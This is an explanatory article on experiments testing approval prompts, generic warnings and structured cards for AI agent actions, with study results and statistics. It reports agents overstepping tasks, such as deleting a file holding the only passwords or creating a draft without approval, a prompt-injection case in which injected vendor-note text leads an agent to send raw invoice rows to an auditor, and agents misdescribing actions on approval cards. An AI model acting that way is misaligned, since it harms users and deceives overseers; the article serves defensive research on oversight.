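# Designing user studies of warnings and approval decisions for AI agent actions

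## Approval prompts and the experiments that test them

An AI agent is software, built around a language model, that carries out tasks using tools such as email, files or payments. Many agents pause before some actions to display an approval prompt, a request for a person to allow or deny the action. Researchers run experiments to test whether the prompt's design changes what people allow. In the simplest experiment, two groups see different designs but judge the same requests, some unsafe and some legitimate, and the researcher counts how many of each kind each group approves.

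Phones and browsers have long asked people for permission, and studies of those prompts supply many of the methods for studying agent approvals. Agent requests are harder to judge because an agent picks its commands as the task unfolds, whereas a phone app asks for access to a known resource, such as the camera. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Let the Agent Do It?* that the person then has to judge both what an operation will do and whether it fits the task.

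### From tool call to approval prompt

A language model only produces output such as text, so to act, it produces a tool call, a structured message that contains the name of a tool and the values to use with it. A call to an email tool, for example, contains the recipient, the text and the attachment. The application around the model receives the call and passes it to the service that runs the tool. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes how software can check the call between those two steps and forward it, block it, or hold it and ask a person.

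Many applications connect models to tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Its specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call. It also recommends that applications ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and show a tool's inputs before calling it, to prevent malicious or accidental data leaks. The specification does not require these measures or prescribe the form of the display.

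Product makers therefore decide which calls lead to a prompt. For example, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a preset for everyday work that lets Codex, the company's coding agent, edit files and run commands inside the working folder without asking. Under this preset, Codex asks before it edits a file elsewhere or runs a command that needs the network.

### How an unsafe request arises

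An action is legitimate if it stays within what the user authorised, judged by the study's standard, and unsafe if it does not. Unsafe requests reach the approval prompt by two main routes.

Overreach occurs when an agent goes beyond the assigned task on its own initiative. Yan had 113 people supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the day's stated goals. For example, the agent offered to call the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had asked for a call, and to read recent bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Overreach is difficult to judge partly because such actions can look helpful.

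Agents can overstep a user's request even when no attacker is involved. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless requests and recorded what else the agents did. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing some rubbish and an old settings file that holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four products they tested deleted the file. Across 500 scenarios, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and the underlying model. OpenHands, which is built to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. Every scenario contained a temptation to overstep, so these figures measure how agents respond to temptation, not how often they overstep in ordinary work.

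The other route is prompt injection. An attacker places instructions in content that the agent will read, such as a web page or a document, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give an example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only summary totals. The agent opens a vendor's note that contains injected instructions, copies the raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv, and asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has allowed the tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. The action is unsafe only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

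The same request could come from overreach, if the agent decided on its own that an auditor would want the detail. The person deciding whether to approve it may see no difference, but the display's designer must consider the cause, because an agent influenced by injected text may also misdescribe what it is about to do. Hossain and colleagues therefore take the facts for their interface from a separate record of tool calls and never from the agent's account.

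### One request on three displays

A plain log is a list of the agent's steps in time order, without interpretation. For the auditor request it might read:

1. Received task: reconcile supplier invoices; send the external auditor summary totals only.
2. Opened supplier invoices.
3. Opened vendor note.
4. Selected raw invoice rows.
5. Wrote selected rows to report.csv.
6. Awaiting approval: send report.csv to external auditor.

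A generic warning is a caution that does not say what is risky about this particular action:

> The agent wants to send report.csv to the external auditor. AI agents can make mistakes. Check this action before you allow it.

A structured card sorts the facts of the one action into fixed fields:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Send an email with one attachment |
| Recipient | External auditor (approved) |
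| Data | report.csv, which contains raw invoice rows |
| Your instruction | "Summary totals only" |
| Effect | The auditor receives the individual invoice rows |
| Reversibility | You cannot recall the email once it has gone |

The log contains the information a careful reader needs, but the reader has to connect the first step with the fourth and fifth. The card shows that connection. Like the interface that Hossain and colleagues tested, the card gives no verdict, so the reader still compares the data with the instruction and decides.

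Suppose instead that the agent had acted properly and report.csv held only totals. Steps 4 and 5 of the log would change, as would the card's entries for data and effect, but the warning would be identical. A generic warning therefore cannot by itself show which of the two requests is unsafe. It can prompt people to open the attachment, or it can make them deny more requests of both kinds, and a study has to be able to distinguish these effects.

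Real prompts mix the three forms. Cloudscape Design System's *User authorized actions* (2025), guidance from Amazon Web Services for designers, describes a dialog with a title, a plain description and an expandable section for the raw details of the call. Its example for a single consequential action, such as deploying new software, resembles a structured card, with fields for the service, version and stage, and a sentence on how long the user can reverse the change. For an irreversible action, the guidance adds either a specific warning or a phrase that the user must type.

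Other prompts give the user very little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and files, counts 31 in which the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For instance, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Study designers should not assume that a raw command is an informative baseline.

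### How current agents ask for permission

Michael and Roesner (2026) give the fullest comparison of permission designs in *How Agents Ask for Permission*. They reviewed 21 proposals for letting users set an agent's permissions, most of them research papers, and then tested five commercial agents between late May and early June 2026. They granted each agent a few permissions, gave it tasks under every available setting, and then tried to revoke the permissions.

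| Agent | How it asked | What the user could change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (chatbot) | Asked under the setting "Needs approval", but sometimes approved an action itself | "Always allow" or "Blocked" instead, for each permission |
| Claude Cowork (desktop agent) | Asked for access to the files in a folder, then kept that access for the session | No way to withdraw access inside the app |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Asked before every action that a permission covered | Nothing; no approval in advance |
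| ChatGPT, agent mode (remote browser) | Offered no permissions to approve or deny | Nothing |
| Codex | Asked by default | An optional automatic reviewer, for the whole session |

Four of the five commercial agents relied on a person's decision at least sometimes. Only three of the 21 research proposals relied on one for enforcement, and most of the others used software to check actions. Experiments on displays are therefore more relevant to the products people use than to the designs researchers have proposed. Michael and Roesner covered only two companies and could not see inside any commercial agent, so the table records the behaviour they observed in mid-2026.

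With Claude set to "Needs approval", the chatbot created an email draft without asking, and Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July. Codex users can switch on an automatic reviewer, which looks at requests that would otherwise go to them. Some users turn prompts off because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds in a session. The requests that reach a person therefore cover only some of the agent's actions, and a study that shows participants every action resembles how only some products work.

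### The terms of an experiment

Two rates describe how participants respond to an approval display. The unsafe approval rate is the share of unsafe actions they approve, and the legitimate approval rate is the share of legitimate actions they approve. With a conventional prompt, which gave only a short description of the action, participants in the study by Hossain and colleagues approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests (55.0%) and 110 of 120 legitimate ones (91.7%). Researchers need both rates because a display that led people to refuse everything would reduce the unsafe approval rate to zero but make the agent useless.

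**Prevalence** is the share of all approval requests that are unsafe. It depends on both the agent's behaviour and the filter that decides which actions reach the person. In Yan's simulated day, people who judged every action saw 18 requests, 7 of them unsafe, a prevalence of 39%. In another condition, an automatic reviewer let 8 legitimate actions through and passed the other 10, including all 7 unsafe ones, to the person. This raised prevalence to 70% with no change in the agent's behaviour. Hossain and colleagues fixed prevalence at 50%. Unsafe requests are probably much rarer in real use, which would make habituation, the decline in attention to a display as it is repeated, a larger concern.

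**Random assignment** means that chance decides which display a participant gets. People differ in caution, experience and trust in software. Chance spreads those differences across the groups, so a gap in approvals larger than chance would produce is evidence that the display had an effect. Random assignment is easy to compromise. Yan's study began with it, but a later round of recruitment placed all the new participants in one condition to increase its numbers. They might differ from the rest in unmeasured ways, so Yan also reports the results for the original random sample alone. Hossain and colleagues state that participants "were assigned" to one of four interfaces, 20 to each, without saying that chance made the assignment, which leaves more room for other explanations of any difference they found.

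Each participant sees only one display in a **between-subjects design** and all of them, usually in varying order, in a **within-subjects design**. A within-subjects design usually needs fewer people because it compares each person's responses across displays. But seeing one display can change how people use the next. Someone who has just used a card with a field for the source of the data may start looking for that source in a log, which would make the log seem better than it is. Yan's study and the study by Hossain and colleagues both used between-subjects designs for the display, but had every participant judge both unsafe and legitimate actions.

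A **confidence interval** shows how uncertain an estimate is. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true value, provided the statistical model is sound. Yan found that people who first wrote standing rules for the agent blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who judged every action, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.1 to 32.1 points. The data are compatible with anything from a modest difference to a very large one. Hossain and colleagues report credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart. Given the data and the model's starting assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies inside a 95% credible interval.

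### The causal question

A study of approval prompts measures whether replacing one display with another changes approvals of unsafe actions and of legitimate ones, by how much, and for which people, actions and setting.

Write *Y*(*d*) for a person's decision on one action under display *d*, with 1 for approval and 0 for denial. For a change from a log to a card there are two effects to estimate:

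- effect on unsafe approvals = average of *Y*(card) − *Y*(log) over unsafe actions
- effect on legitimate approvals = average of *Y*(card) − *Y*(log) over legitimate actions

Researchers can't observe how the same person would respond to a request for the first time both with and without the card. They can instead assign people to groups at random and use one group's average to estimate what the other group would have done. The card is a clear improvement if unsafe approvals fall and legitimate ones fall little or not at all. If both fall by similar amounts, the card may only have made people more reluctant to approve requests in general.

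Each average depends on the people, actions and circumstances studied, and the choice of actions alone can change it a lot. Among Yan's participants who judged every action, 88.2% approved the call to the airport and 20.6% approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling, though both were overreach by Yan's standard. In a study that used only actions like the call, people would approve nearly everything, and a new display would have far more room to help. Circumstances also matter. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, who said that how closely they check a request depends on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of the action. These are self-reports, but they give good reason to doubt that one average effect holds everywhere.

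The definition also requires that the groups judge the same requests, and a permission design can unintentionally break this condition. Yan's participants who wrote standing rules approved 66.8% of the overreach requests they saw, compared with 40.3% among those who judged every action. But the rule writers saw a request only if their own rule for that kind of action was "ask". Rules of "never" or "allow" had already settled 46 of the 245 cases, and the people who wrote "never" may well have been the most likely to refuse. Yan therefore treats the gap in approvals at the prompt as an association and compares the designs on all seven overreach actions, including those decided without a prompt.

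## Separating the effects of a log, a warning and a card

Even when every group judges the same requests, a difference in approvals can be hard to explain because the displays differ in several ways at once. Suppose one group sees the plain log of the auditor request, another sees the structured card, and the card group approves fewer unsafe actions. The card may have helped because it includes a fact missing from the log, that the user cannot recall the email once it is sent. It may also have helped because it puts the data next to the instruction, or only because a bordered box draws more attention than lines of text. A product team would add a line to the log in the first case, change the layout in the second, and add a border in the third.

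### What differs between the displays

The three displays differ in at least six ingredients. The entries below describe typical versions of each display.

| Ingredient | Plain log | Generic warning | Structured card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts shown | Every recorded step, relevant or not | The action and a general caution | Selected facts about one action |
| Arrangement | Time order | A sentence or two | Fixed fields |
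| Salience (how strongly it draws the eye) | Low | High, often with a colour or icon | Medium to high |
| Interruption | Sometimes none, if the log sits in a side panel | Usually stops the task | Usually stops the task |
| Stated verdict | None | A vague suggestion of danger | None, or a label such as "High risk" |
| Source of the text | Recording software or the agent | The product's designers, in advance | Recording software, the agent or another model |

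Researchers can remove some of these differences by showing the log in the same kind of window as the card instead of a side panel. The log can fill the window, under the same heading and above the same buttons, and stop the task in the same way. This equalises interruption and most of the salience, although a table with field names will probably still be more noticeable than a list.

A study of card layout should leave out verdicts, such as the label "This breaks your instruction", or vary them separately. A participant who sees a verdict can deny the request without reading anything else. The unsafe approval rate then depends mainly on how often the verdict is right and how often people obey it, and the researcher learns little about the fields beneath it.

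A change of format can also improve one outcome and worsen another. McDonald, Reeder and colleagues, in *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats*, tested website privacy policies with 749 people. Participants were faster with standardised formats than with ordinary text, but with layered policies, which add a short standardised summary to the full text, they were also less accurate. Measuring only speed would have made the layered policies look like an improvement.

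### Matching the information

An information-matched control presents the same facts as the tested display but arranges them differently. If the groups seeing the two versions still get different results, the difference cannot be due to one group seeing a fact that the other did not.

The reasoning behind such controls comes from cognitive science. *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) compares sentences and diagrams that are informationally equivalent, meaning that a reader could work out from either one everything the other contains. Equivalent displays can still require very different amounts of work. A diagram often shows directly what a reader would have to derive from the sentences, sometimes with great effort. The log and card for the auditor request differ in the same way, because the log leaves the reader to connect the steps.

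To build a matched pair, a researcher can go through the card field by field and ask whether someone with unlimited time and only the log could fill it in. The log and card in the auditor example fail this check. The log supplies the instruction, the action and the origin of the data, but it does not state that the auditor is an approved recipient or that the user cannot recall the email. A matched log needs two more entries:

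- Checked recipient: external auditor is on the approved list.
- Checked email service: no recall after sending.

The researcher should also check for information that is in the log but missing from the card. The log records that the agent opened a vendor's note, which a suspicious reader might use. The card omits this, so the researcher should either add a field to the card for the sources the agent opened or remove the entry from the log.

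Strict matching can make both the card and the log unrealistic. A card is useful partly because it leaves out irrelevant steps, but a matched card must include everything in the log. For a long task, it may be longer than any card a company would release. A matched log may also be far more informative than current prompts, some of which show only a command. A team deciding whether to replace its existing prompt should therefore include that prompt as another condition. Comparing the card with the existing prompt estimates the whole benefit of the change, while comparing the card with the matched log estimates the part due to how the information is arranged.

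A test of privacy notices for the US government suggests that the layout of information can affect decisions. Researchers asked 1,000 people to make choices using only the notices, then assessed the quality of those choices. Out-Law News, a legal news service, reported that a table led to better judgements than prose, a typical existing notice or a set of sample clauses. The comparison between the table and the prose notice is the most relevant here. The sample-clause notice contained only the wording that companies use to comply with the law, so it may have differed from the table in content as well as layout.

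### Adding one ingredient at a time

A researcher can also build a series of displays, each adding one element to the previous display. The difference in outcomes between consecutive displays then estimates the effect of the added element.

Benton, Camp and Garg used a short version of this approach in *Studying the Effectiveness of Android Application Permissions Requests*. They found that Android's permission requests were ineffective, even with an added text warning, but that an app's download count strongly affected whether people installed it. Studies of agents should hold similar cues constant, such as a well-known company's name beside the request, because a strong cue can outweigh the effect of the log, warning or card being tested.

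The order in which a series adds ingredients affects the results. A statement of consequences may seem to have little effect if the researcher adds it after a full log has alerted most of the people who were going to notice the problem. The same statement might have a large effect if added directly to a bare prompt. A series therefore estimates what each ingredient adds to the display that came before it.

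### The Cumulative Consent Ledger study

Hossain and colleagues combined a series of displays with an information-matched control. They compared three simpler displays with their own design, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, which is a structured card that also shows what the action would do given the earlier steps.

| Display | Exact details of the call | User's original restriction | Earlier steps | Combined consequence |
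|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | No | No | No | No |
| Exact-action prompt | Yes | No | No | No |
| Chronological log | Yes | Yes | In time order | No |
| Consent Ledger | Yes | Yes | Linked to the action | Yes |

The Ledger shows the user's restriction at the top, quoted word for word, and the file's history below it, beside the details of the pending action. Directly above the decision buttons, it shows a short statement that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer those rows to the approved auditor. The screen highlights the recorded events that support this statement, and the person can open them. The Ledger gives no verdict, and every fact on it also appears in the chronological log.

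The participants were 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, 20 for each display. After two practice requests, each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The scenarios covered email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, with up to 12 steps before the request. Some unsafe requests, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, were recognisable from the call alone, while others, like the auditor request, required knowledge of earlier steps.

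| Outcome | Conventional prompt | Exact-action prompt | Chronological log | Consent Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved (of 120) | 66 (55.0%) | 52 (43.3%) | 39 (32.5%) | 29 (24.2%) |
| Legitimate requests approved (of 120) | 110 (91.7%) | 108 (90.0%) | 105 (87.5%) | 103 (85.8%) |
| Comprehension accuracy | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median decision time | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
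| Workload score (higher is more demanding) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

Participants with the Ledger approved 37 fewer unsafe requests than those with the conventional prompt. The chronological log alone accounted for 27 of these, so most of the reduction came with the extra information and the rest with its arrangement. The approval rate for legitimate requests also fell from each display to the next, by 5.8 percentage points overall. A later section examines whether these changes reflect better judgement or greater caution.

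Compared with the exact-action prompt, the log added both the user's restriction and the history of the task, so the results cannot separate the effects of the two. The restriction may have mattered more in this study than it would in a product, because real users have usually written the instruction themselves and remember at least some of it. Participants were reviewing scenarios, and if they had no other reminder of the restriction, the log gave them information that many real users would already have.

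The comparison between the log and the Ledger is more informative because both presented the same facts. The raw difference in unsafe approvals was 8.3 percentage points. Hossain and colleagues then used a statistical model that adjusted for task type, number of steps and request order. The model also allowed for some people approving more readily than others and some scenarios being harder. Treating the 960 decisions as coming from 960 separate people would have made the result look more precise than it was.

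After adjustment, the approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the Ledger than with the log (95% credible interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher). The odds ratio for approving an unsafe request with the Ledger rather than the log was 0.61 (0.29 to 1.27). These results favour the Ledger but are also compatible with no benefit. The adjusted approval rate for legitimate requests was 1.7 points lower with the Ledger (10.9 points lower to 7.5 points higher), so the Ledger may have had no effect on useful approvals or may have reduced them substantially.

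Comprehension was 5.1 points higher with the Ledger after adjustment, but that interval, from −4.1 to 14.8, also included zero. The clearest difference was in decision time. Participants decided about 5.4 seconds faster with the Ledger than with the log, and the interval, from 11.0 to 0.1 seconds faster, just excluded zero. That interval applies only to this set of scenarios and does not account for how results might vary with others. Workload was almost the same for the log and the Ledger, and both were much more demanding than the conventional prompt. The Ledger may have saved people some effort in piecing together the history, but they still had to read the evidence.

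The apparent benefit varied with the type of unsafe request. In workflows with 12 steps, participants approved 13 of 60 unsafe requests with the Ledger and 20 of 60 with the log. But when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, they approved 7 of 30 with each display. These groups of requests are small and overlap, so a benefit could have gone undetected. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to describe how data passes through several files, and that a diagram or a step-by-step account may work better. In the auditor example, the raw rows pass directly into report.csv. If the agent had first copied them into a spreadsheet, merged that with another spreadsheet and exported the result, one sentence about the final file would leave out most of those steps.

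The Ledger had a different layout from the log, and it also linked events to the pending action, highlighted the evidence and stated the consequence. Even a precise result would not have shown which of these changes worked. The researchers call their analysis exploratory. They did not preregister it by publishing a plan before collecting the data, so readers cannot check whether the researchers chose their model and main comparisons before seeing the results.

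The study also did not test a generic warning, so it provides no evidence on whether the Ledger outperforms one or whether adding one to the Ledger would help.

### Crossing a warning with a card

Researchers can answer such questions with a factorial design, which tests two or more factors in every combination. The simplest version, a 2×2 design, varies how the facts are presented (a matched log or a card) and whether a generic warning appears. Researchers randomly assign each participant to one of the four groups. The results below are invented to show the calculation.

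| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Log, no warning | 40% | 90% |
| Log with warning | 30% | 80% |
| Card, no warning | 25% | 88% |
| Card with warning | 23% | 79% |

Write *p*(*c*, *w*) for an approval rate, where *c* is 1 for the card and 0 for the log, and *w* is 1 when the warning is present and 0 when it is absent. The main effect of the card is its average effect with and without the warning:

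main effect of card = ½ × {[*p*(1,0) − *p*(0,0)] + [*p*(1,1) − *p*(0,1)]}

For unsafe requests, this is ½ × (−15 − 7), or −11 percentage points, and for legitimate requests it is −1.5 points. The same calculation for the warning gives −6 points for unsafe requests and −9.5 for legitimate ones. In this example, the card mostly helps people reject unsafe requests, while the warning makes them reject more requests of both kinds.

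The interaction measures how much the warning's effect changes when the card replaces the log:

interaction = [*p*(1,1) − *p*(1,0)] − [*p*(0,1) − *p*(0,0)]

For unsafe requests this is −2 − (−10), or +8 points. The warning prevents 10 unsafe approvals per 100 unsafe requests when people have the log, but only 2 when they have the card. With the card, it still reduces legitimate approvals by 9 per 100 legitimate requests. A team that already uses this card would have little reason to add the warning.

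If the researchers had tested only the log without a warning and the card with one, they would have seen unsafe approvals fall by 17 points and legitimate approvals by 11. They might then have attributed the lost legitimate approvals to the card, although the warning caused most of them.

Factorial designs also use participants efficiently. With 200 people in four groups of 50, researchers can compare the 100 who see a card with the 100 who see a log, and also compare the 100 who see a warning with the 100 who don't. Interactions are harder to estimate because, with equal groups and similar variation, their standard error is twice that of a main effect. Researchers who care about interactions therefore need a larger sample.

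The scale of measurement can also affect whether a warning and a display appear to interact. Suppose a warning reduces unsafe approvals from 40% to 30% with one display and from 20% to 14% with another. The reductions of 10 and 6 percentage points suggest an interaction, but the odds ratios of 0.64 and 0.65 suggest almost none. Logistic models, like the one Hossain and colleagues used, work with odds, but a product team usually wants to know how many unsafe actions a display would prevent. A study should therefore report the four raw rates along with the model's result.

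### Designs with more ingredients

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered difficult questions with the help of a fictional model called Theta. The researchers crossed three factors: whether Theta's answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation and whether it included clickable sources. They prepared all the responses in advance, which gave them control over each feature, and each participant saw responses of every type.

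Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Sources increased reliance on correct answers by a smaller amount and reduced reliance on incorrect ones. Comparing only a bare answer with a response that included both features would have mixed these effects together. Relying on an incorrect answer resembles approving an unsafe action, and relying on a correct one resembles approving a legitimate action. Believing an answer is still different from authorising an action, but the results are a reason to test a written justification on an approval card separately from a link to the evidence.

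Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. This evidence is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign which explanations contained contradictions. Contradictions occurred naturally in 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, and those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. A factorial design prevents this problem only for features that the researchers assign.

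Six ingredients with two versions each can be combined into 64 displays, and some of these make no sense, such as a generic warning with fixed fields but no facts to put in them. Researchers can reduce the number by first finding out which ingredients matter. Kim and colleagues began by watching 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and chose to study explanations, sources and contradictions because participants responded to them.

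Another approach is to test many combinations but show each person only a few, as Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel (2025) did in *The Power of Words*, a preregistered study of phone permission requests. They first examined 720 sentences and 428 screenshots from Android apps to see how developers explain their requests. They then used the common elements to build 320 texts, which varied the permission, the tone, how specifically the purpose was described, whether the phrasing was positive or negative, and any additional information. All the texts appeared in the same dialog, so its visual design could not explain differences in their effects.

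Each of the 960 participants judged four texts, which gave an average of 12 decisions per text. That is too few to compare individual texts, but each ingredient appeared in many of them. About 1,920 decisions involved a specific purpose, such as scanning documents, and the same number involved a vague one. A specific purpose made people feel better informed but had no clear effect on approvals. Adding interactions to the model did not improve it.

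The study had no unsafe or legitimate requests, so it can't show whether any wording improved people's decisions. An agent study using this design would also need to vary whether the action is safe.

### Who writes the text on the card

The study by Elbitar and colleagues included a promise from the app's developer not to collect or transfer personal data outside the phone. Participants had no way to check the promise, yet it increased the odds of approval by 43%. For a typical participant and the plainest request, the model's estimates imply that the probability of approval rose from about 64% to about 72%. A reassuring sentence can therefore make approval more likely even when the party making the request wrote it.

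An agent that writes its own approval card is in a similar position to the developer. Even without an attacker, it may describe an action incorrectly because it has misunderstood the task or lost track of what a file contains. In the auditor example, the agent might write "Send the requested summary to the auditor", which sounds legitimate and hides the only fact that matters. A well-designed layout could add to the problem by making a false statement look official.

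Hossain and colleagues instead fill the card from a separate record that the agent can't edit. Their system records the exact values and effects of each tool call and tracks where data came from. When the agent writes a file, the file inherits the origins of everything that went into it. When the agent asks to send the file, the system uses this history to produce the statement of consequences. It also ties the person's approval to the exact values on the screen, because a correct card offers no protection if the action changes after approval.

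A trusted record can still be incomplete or misleading. The tracking rule errs towards keeping origins, so that sensitive ones do not disappear from the record. As a result, a file of totals calculated from raw invoice rows has those rows recorded as an origin, even if it no longer contains them. A card that reported only the origin could make a legitimate file look unsafe. The record may also have gaps, because the recorder captures only the tools it can observe.

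In a separate test without participants, Hossain and colleagues measured how often their system recognised violations. Of 120 requests that contained a violation, the system raised an alert for 107, missed 7 and reported insufficient evidence for 6. It raised 5 false alerts across 120 matching legitimate requests. Of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, it detected 69 when the record was complete and 51 when the researchers removed part of it.

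The user study did not include such failures. All the consequence statements shown to participants were assumed to be correct, so the 24.2% unsafe approval rate describes the Ledger when its content is right. If the card omitted the problem in 10% of unsafe requests, and people approved those as often as legitimate ones (85.8%), the overall unsafe approval rate would rise to 30.4%, close to the 32.5% for the log. This calculation is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how people respond when the Ledger is wrong.

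Researchers could vary whether the card's content is correct, wrong or openly incomplete, for both unsafe and legitimate actions. For an unsafe request, the wrong card might describe the attachment as summary totals when the linked record shows raw rows. For a legitimate request, it might describe raw rows that the attachment does not contain. An incomplete card would list the file's contents as unknown. The researchers would record how often people open the underlying evidence and whether they then change their decision.

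Researchers could test the effect of the text's stated source separately by showing everyone identical words and telling some participants that the agent wrote them and others that they came from an independent record. This would show whether people trust the two sources differently. Finding out which source is more accurate would require a separate comparison of each source's text with what the agent actually did.

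## When a generic warning changes what people notice

Unlike a card, a generic warning can't describe an action wrongly, because it doesn't describe any particular action. But it leaves people to find any problem themselves. Whether it helps depends on when it appears and what people do after seeing it.

### Types of warning

Warnings differ in how hard they are to ignore. A passive notice appears once or sits in the background, and people can continue without responding. A persistent reminder stays on the screen or returns with each of the agent's replies. An interrupting alert stops the task until the person responds.

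Passive notices performed poorly in older security research. Korka, Salehzadeh Niksirat and Cherubini (2023), in *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings*, review studies in which browser security toolbars failed to prevent phishing and people rarely read privacy notices placed behind links. In another study they cite, 53% of participants entered their passwords on a banking site despite more direct security warnings. The review also summarises advice from Microsoft's usable security team to interrupt people only when the decision requires them and they can realistically make a better-informed choice.

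Warnings also differ in what triggers them. Some appear on every action, while others appear only when software called a detector examines an action and flags it as potentially unsafe.

| Type | On every action or session | Only when a detector flags something |
|---|---|---|
| Passive notice | A caution at the start of each session | A mark beside one entry in the activity list |
| Persistent reminder | An icon beside every reply | An icon that changes colour and stays that way |
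| Interrupting alert | A dialog before every action | A dialog before flagged actions |

An approval prompt interrupts people in both groups, so adding a generic warning to one group's prompt tests the effect of the warning's words and appearance.

### What a warning reveals about one action

As the auditor example showed, a caution that appears on every request cannot show which one is unsafe. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, expresses this exactly. Suppose 1 in 100 requests is unsafe, and write *U* for an unsafe action, *L* for a legitimate one and *W* for the appearance of the warning:

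P(*U* | *W*) / P(*L* | *W*) = [P(*U*) / P(*L*)] × [P(*W* | *U*) / P(*W* | *L*)]

The left side gives the odds that the action is unsafe once the warning has appeared. The first term on the right gives the odds beforehand, here 1 to 99. The last term, the likelihood ratio, is the probability that the warning appears on an unsafe action divided by the probability that it appears on a legitimate one. If the warning appears on every action, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 99.

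A warning on every payment has nearly the same weakness. Payments may deserve more suspicion than calendar entries, but the person can already see that the action is a payment. The warning adds evidence only if it appears more often on unsafe payments than on legitimate ones.

When a detector controls a generic warning, the warning can be evidence about the action because whether it appears depends on the action. People can use that evidence only if they know, or gradually learn, why the warning appears. A participant who sees the warning for the first time cannot tell whether every action triggers it. Researchers should therefore decide what participants will know about the trigger and report what they told them.

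A warning shown on every action can still change decisions by making people more attentive or more cautious. If it leads someone to check an action, their evidence about whether that action is safe comes from the check rather than the warning. Some added caution may be justified, since a person who believed that agents never make mistakes learns that they do. But this applies to all the agent's requests, so it doesn't help the person identify the unsafe one.

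To see how the two effects differ, suppose 30% of people check a request and the rest approve it without checking. Those who check detect 60% of violations and mistakenly refuse 5% of legitimate actions.

| Situation | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 82% | 98.5% |
| Warning raises checking from 30% to 60% | 64% | 97% |
| Warning makes 20% of non-checkers deny | 68% | 84.5% |

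The two warnings reduce unsafe approvals by similar amounts, but the second blocks far more legitimate work. The benefit of checking also depends on what the display shows. If a prompt contained no sign of the violation and people had nowhere else to look, doubling the number of checks would not prevent any unsafe approvals.

### When attention is enough

A generic warning could still be useful without contradicting the Bayesian argument. People may already have the evidence they need but fail to use it, in which case a reminder might be enough.

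*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that supports this possibility. Each of 419 people rated the accuracy of 18 chatbot answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Six answers were correct, six contained subtle fabrications and six contained obvious ones. About half the participants, chosen at random, saw a caution with every answer that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts.

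| Answer | Average rating without warning | Average rating with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtly false | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Obviously false | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning gave no information about any individual answer, yet people became more sceptical of the false answers and not of the correct ones. The 95% confidence interval for the change in ratings of correct answers, calculated from the published statistics, is roughly 0.1 points either side of zero, so a large loss of trust in them is unlikely. But the benefit was small. The share of subtly false answers that people recognised rose from 25.3% to 31.8%, so they still missed about two-thirds of them. For obviously false answers, the share rose from 48.4% to 57.4%.

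These participants could check an answer against their general knowledge. Nahar and colleagues acknowledge that greater motivation helps only people who have the ability or knowledge to spot an error. Someone approving an agent's action can't tell from general knowledge that report.csv contains raw invoice rows. Participants also had to rate the accuracy of answers, two-thirds of which were false, so they had more reason to look for errors than someone approving an agent's routine requests.

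The warning affected behaviour less than beliefs. People who saw it clicked "dislike" more often on false answers, but it had no clear effect on how often they liked or shared them. Sharing an answer is more like authorising an action than rating its accuracy is, so a study of approvals should not assume that people who become more doubtful will also deny the request. Earlier research on news is also mixed. Nahar and colleagues cite one study in which warning labels reduced belief in misinformation and another in which warnings reduced trust in authentic news.

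Attention therefore seems able to help when the evidence is available and the person can interpret it. If so, a generic warning should prevent more unsafe approvals when it appears with an informative log than with a prompt that shows only a file name. Researchers could test this by adding the same warning to both displays.

### False alarms when unsafe actions are rare

A detector's value depends on how many violations it catches and how often it flags legitimate actions. In the test by Hossain and colleagues, the Consent Ledger's monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations (89.2%) and 5 of 120 legitimate requests (4.2%), so a violation was 21.4 times as likely to be flagged as a legitimate request.

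Precision is the share of alerts that concern unsafe actions. For a prevalence *p*, the monitor's precision is:

precision = 0.892*p* / [0.892*p* + 0.042(1 − *p*)]

The table applies the two rates to 10,000 requests.

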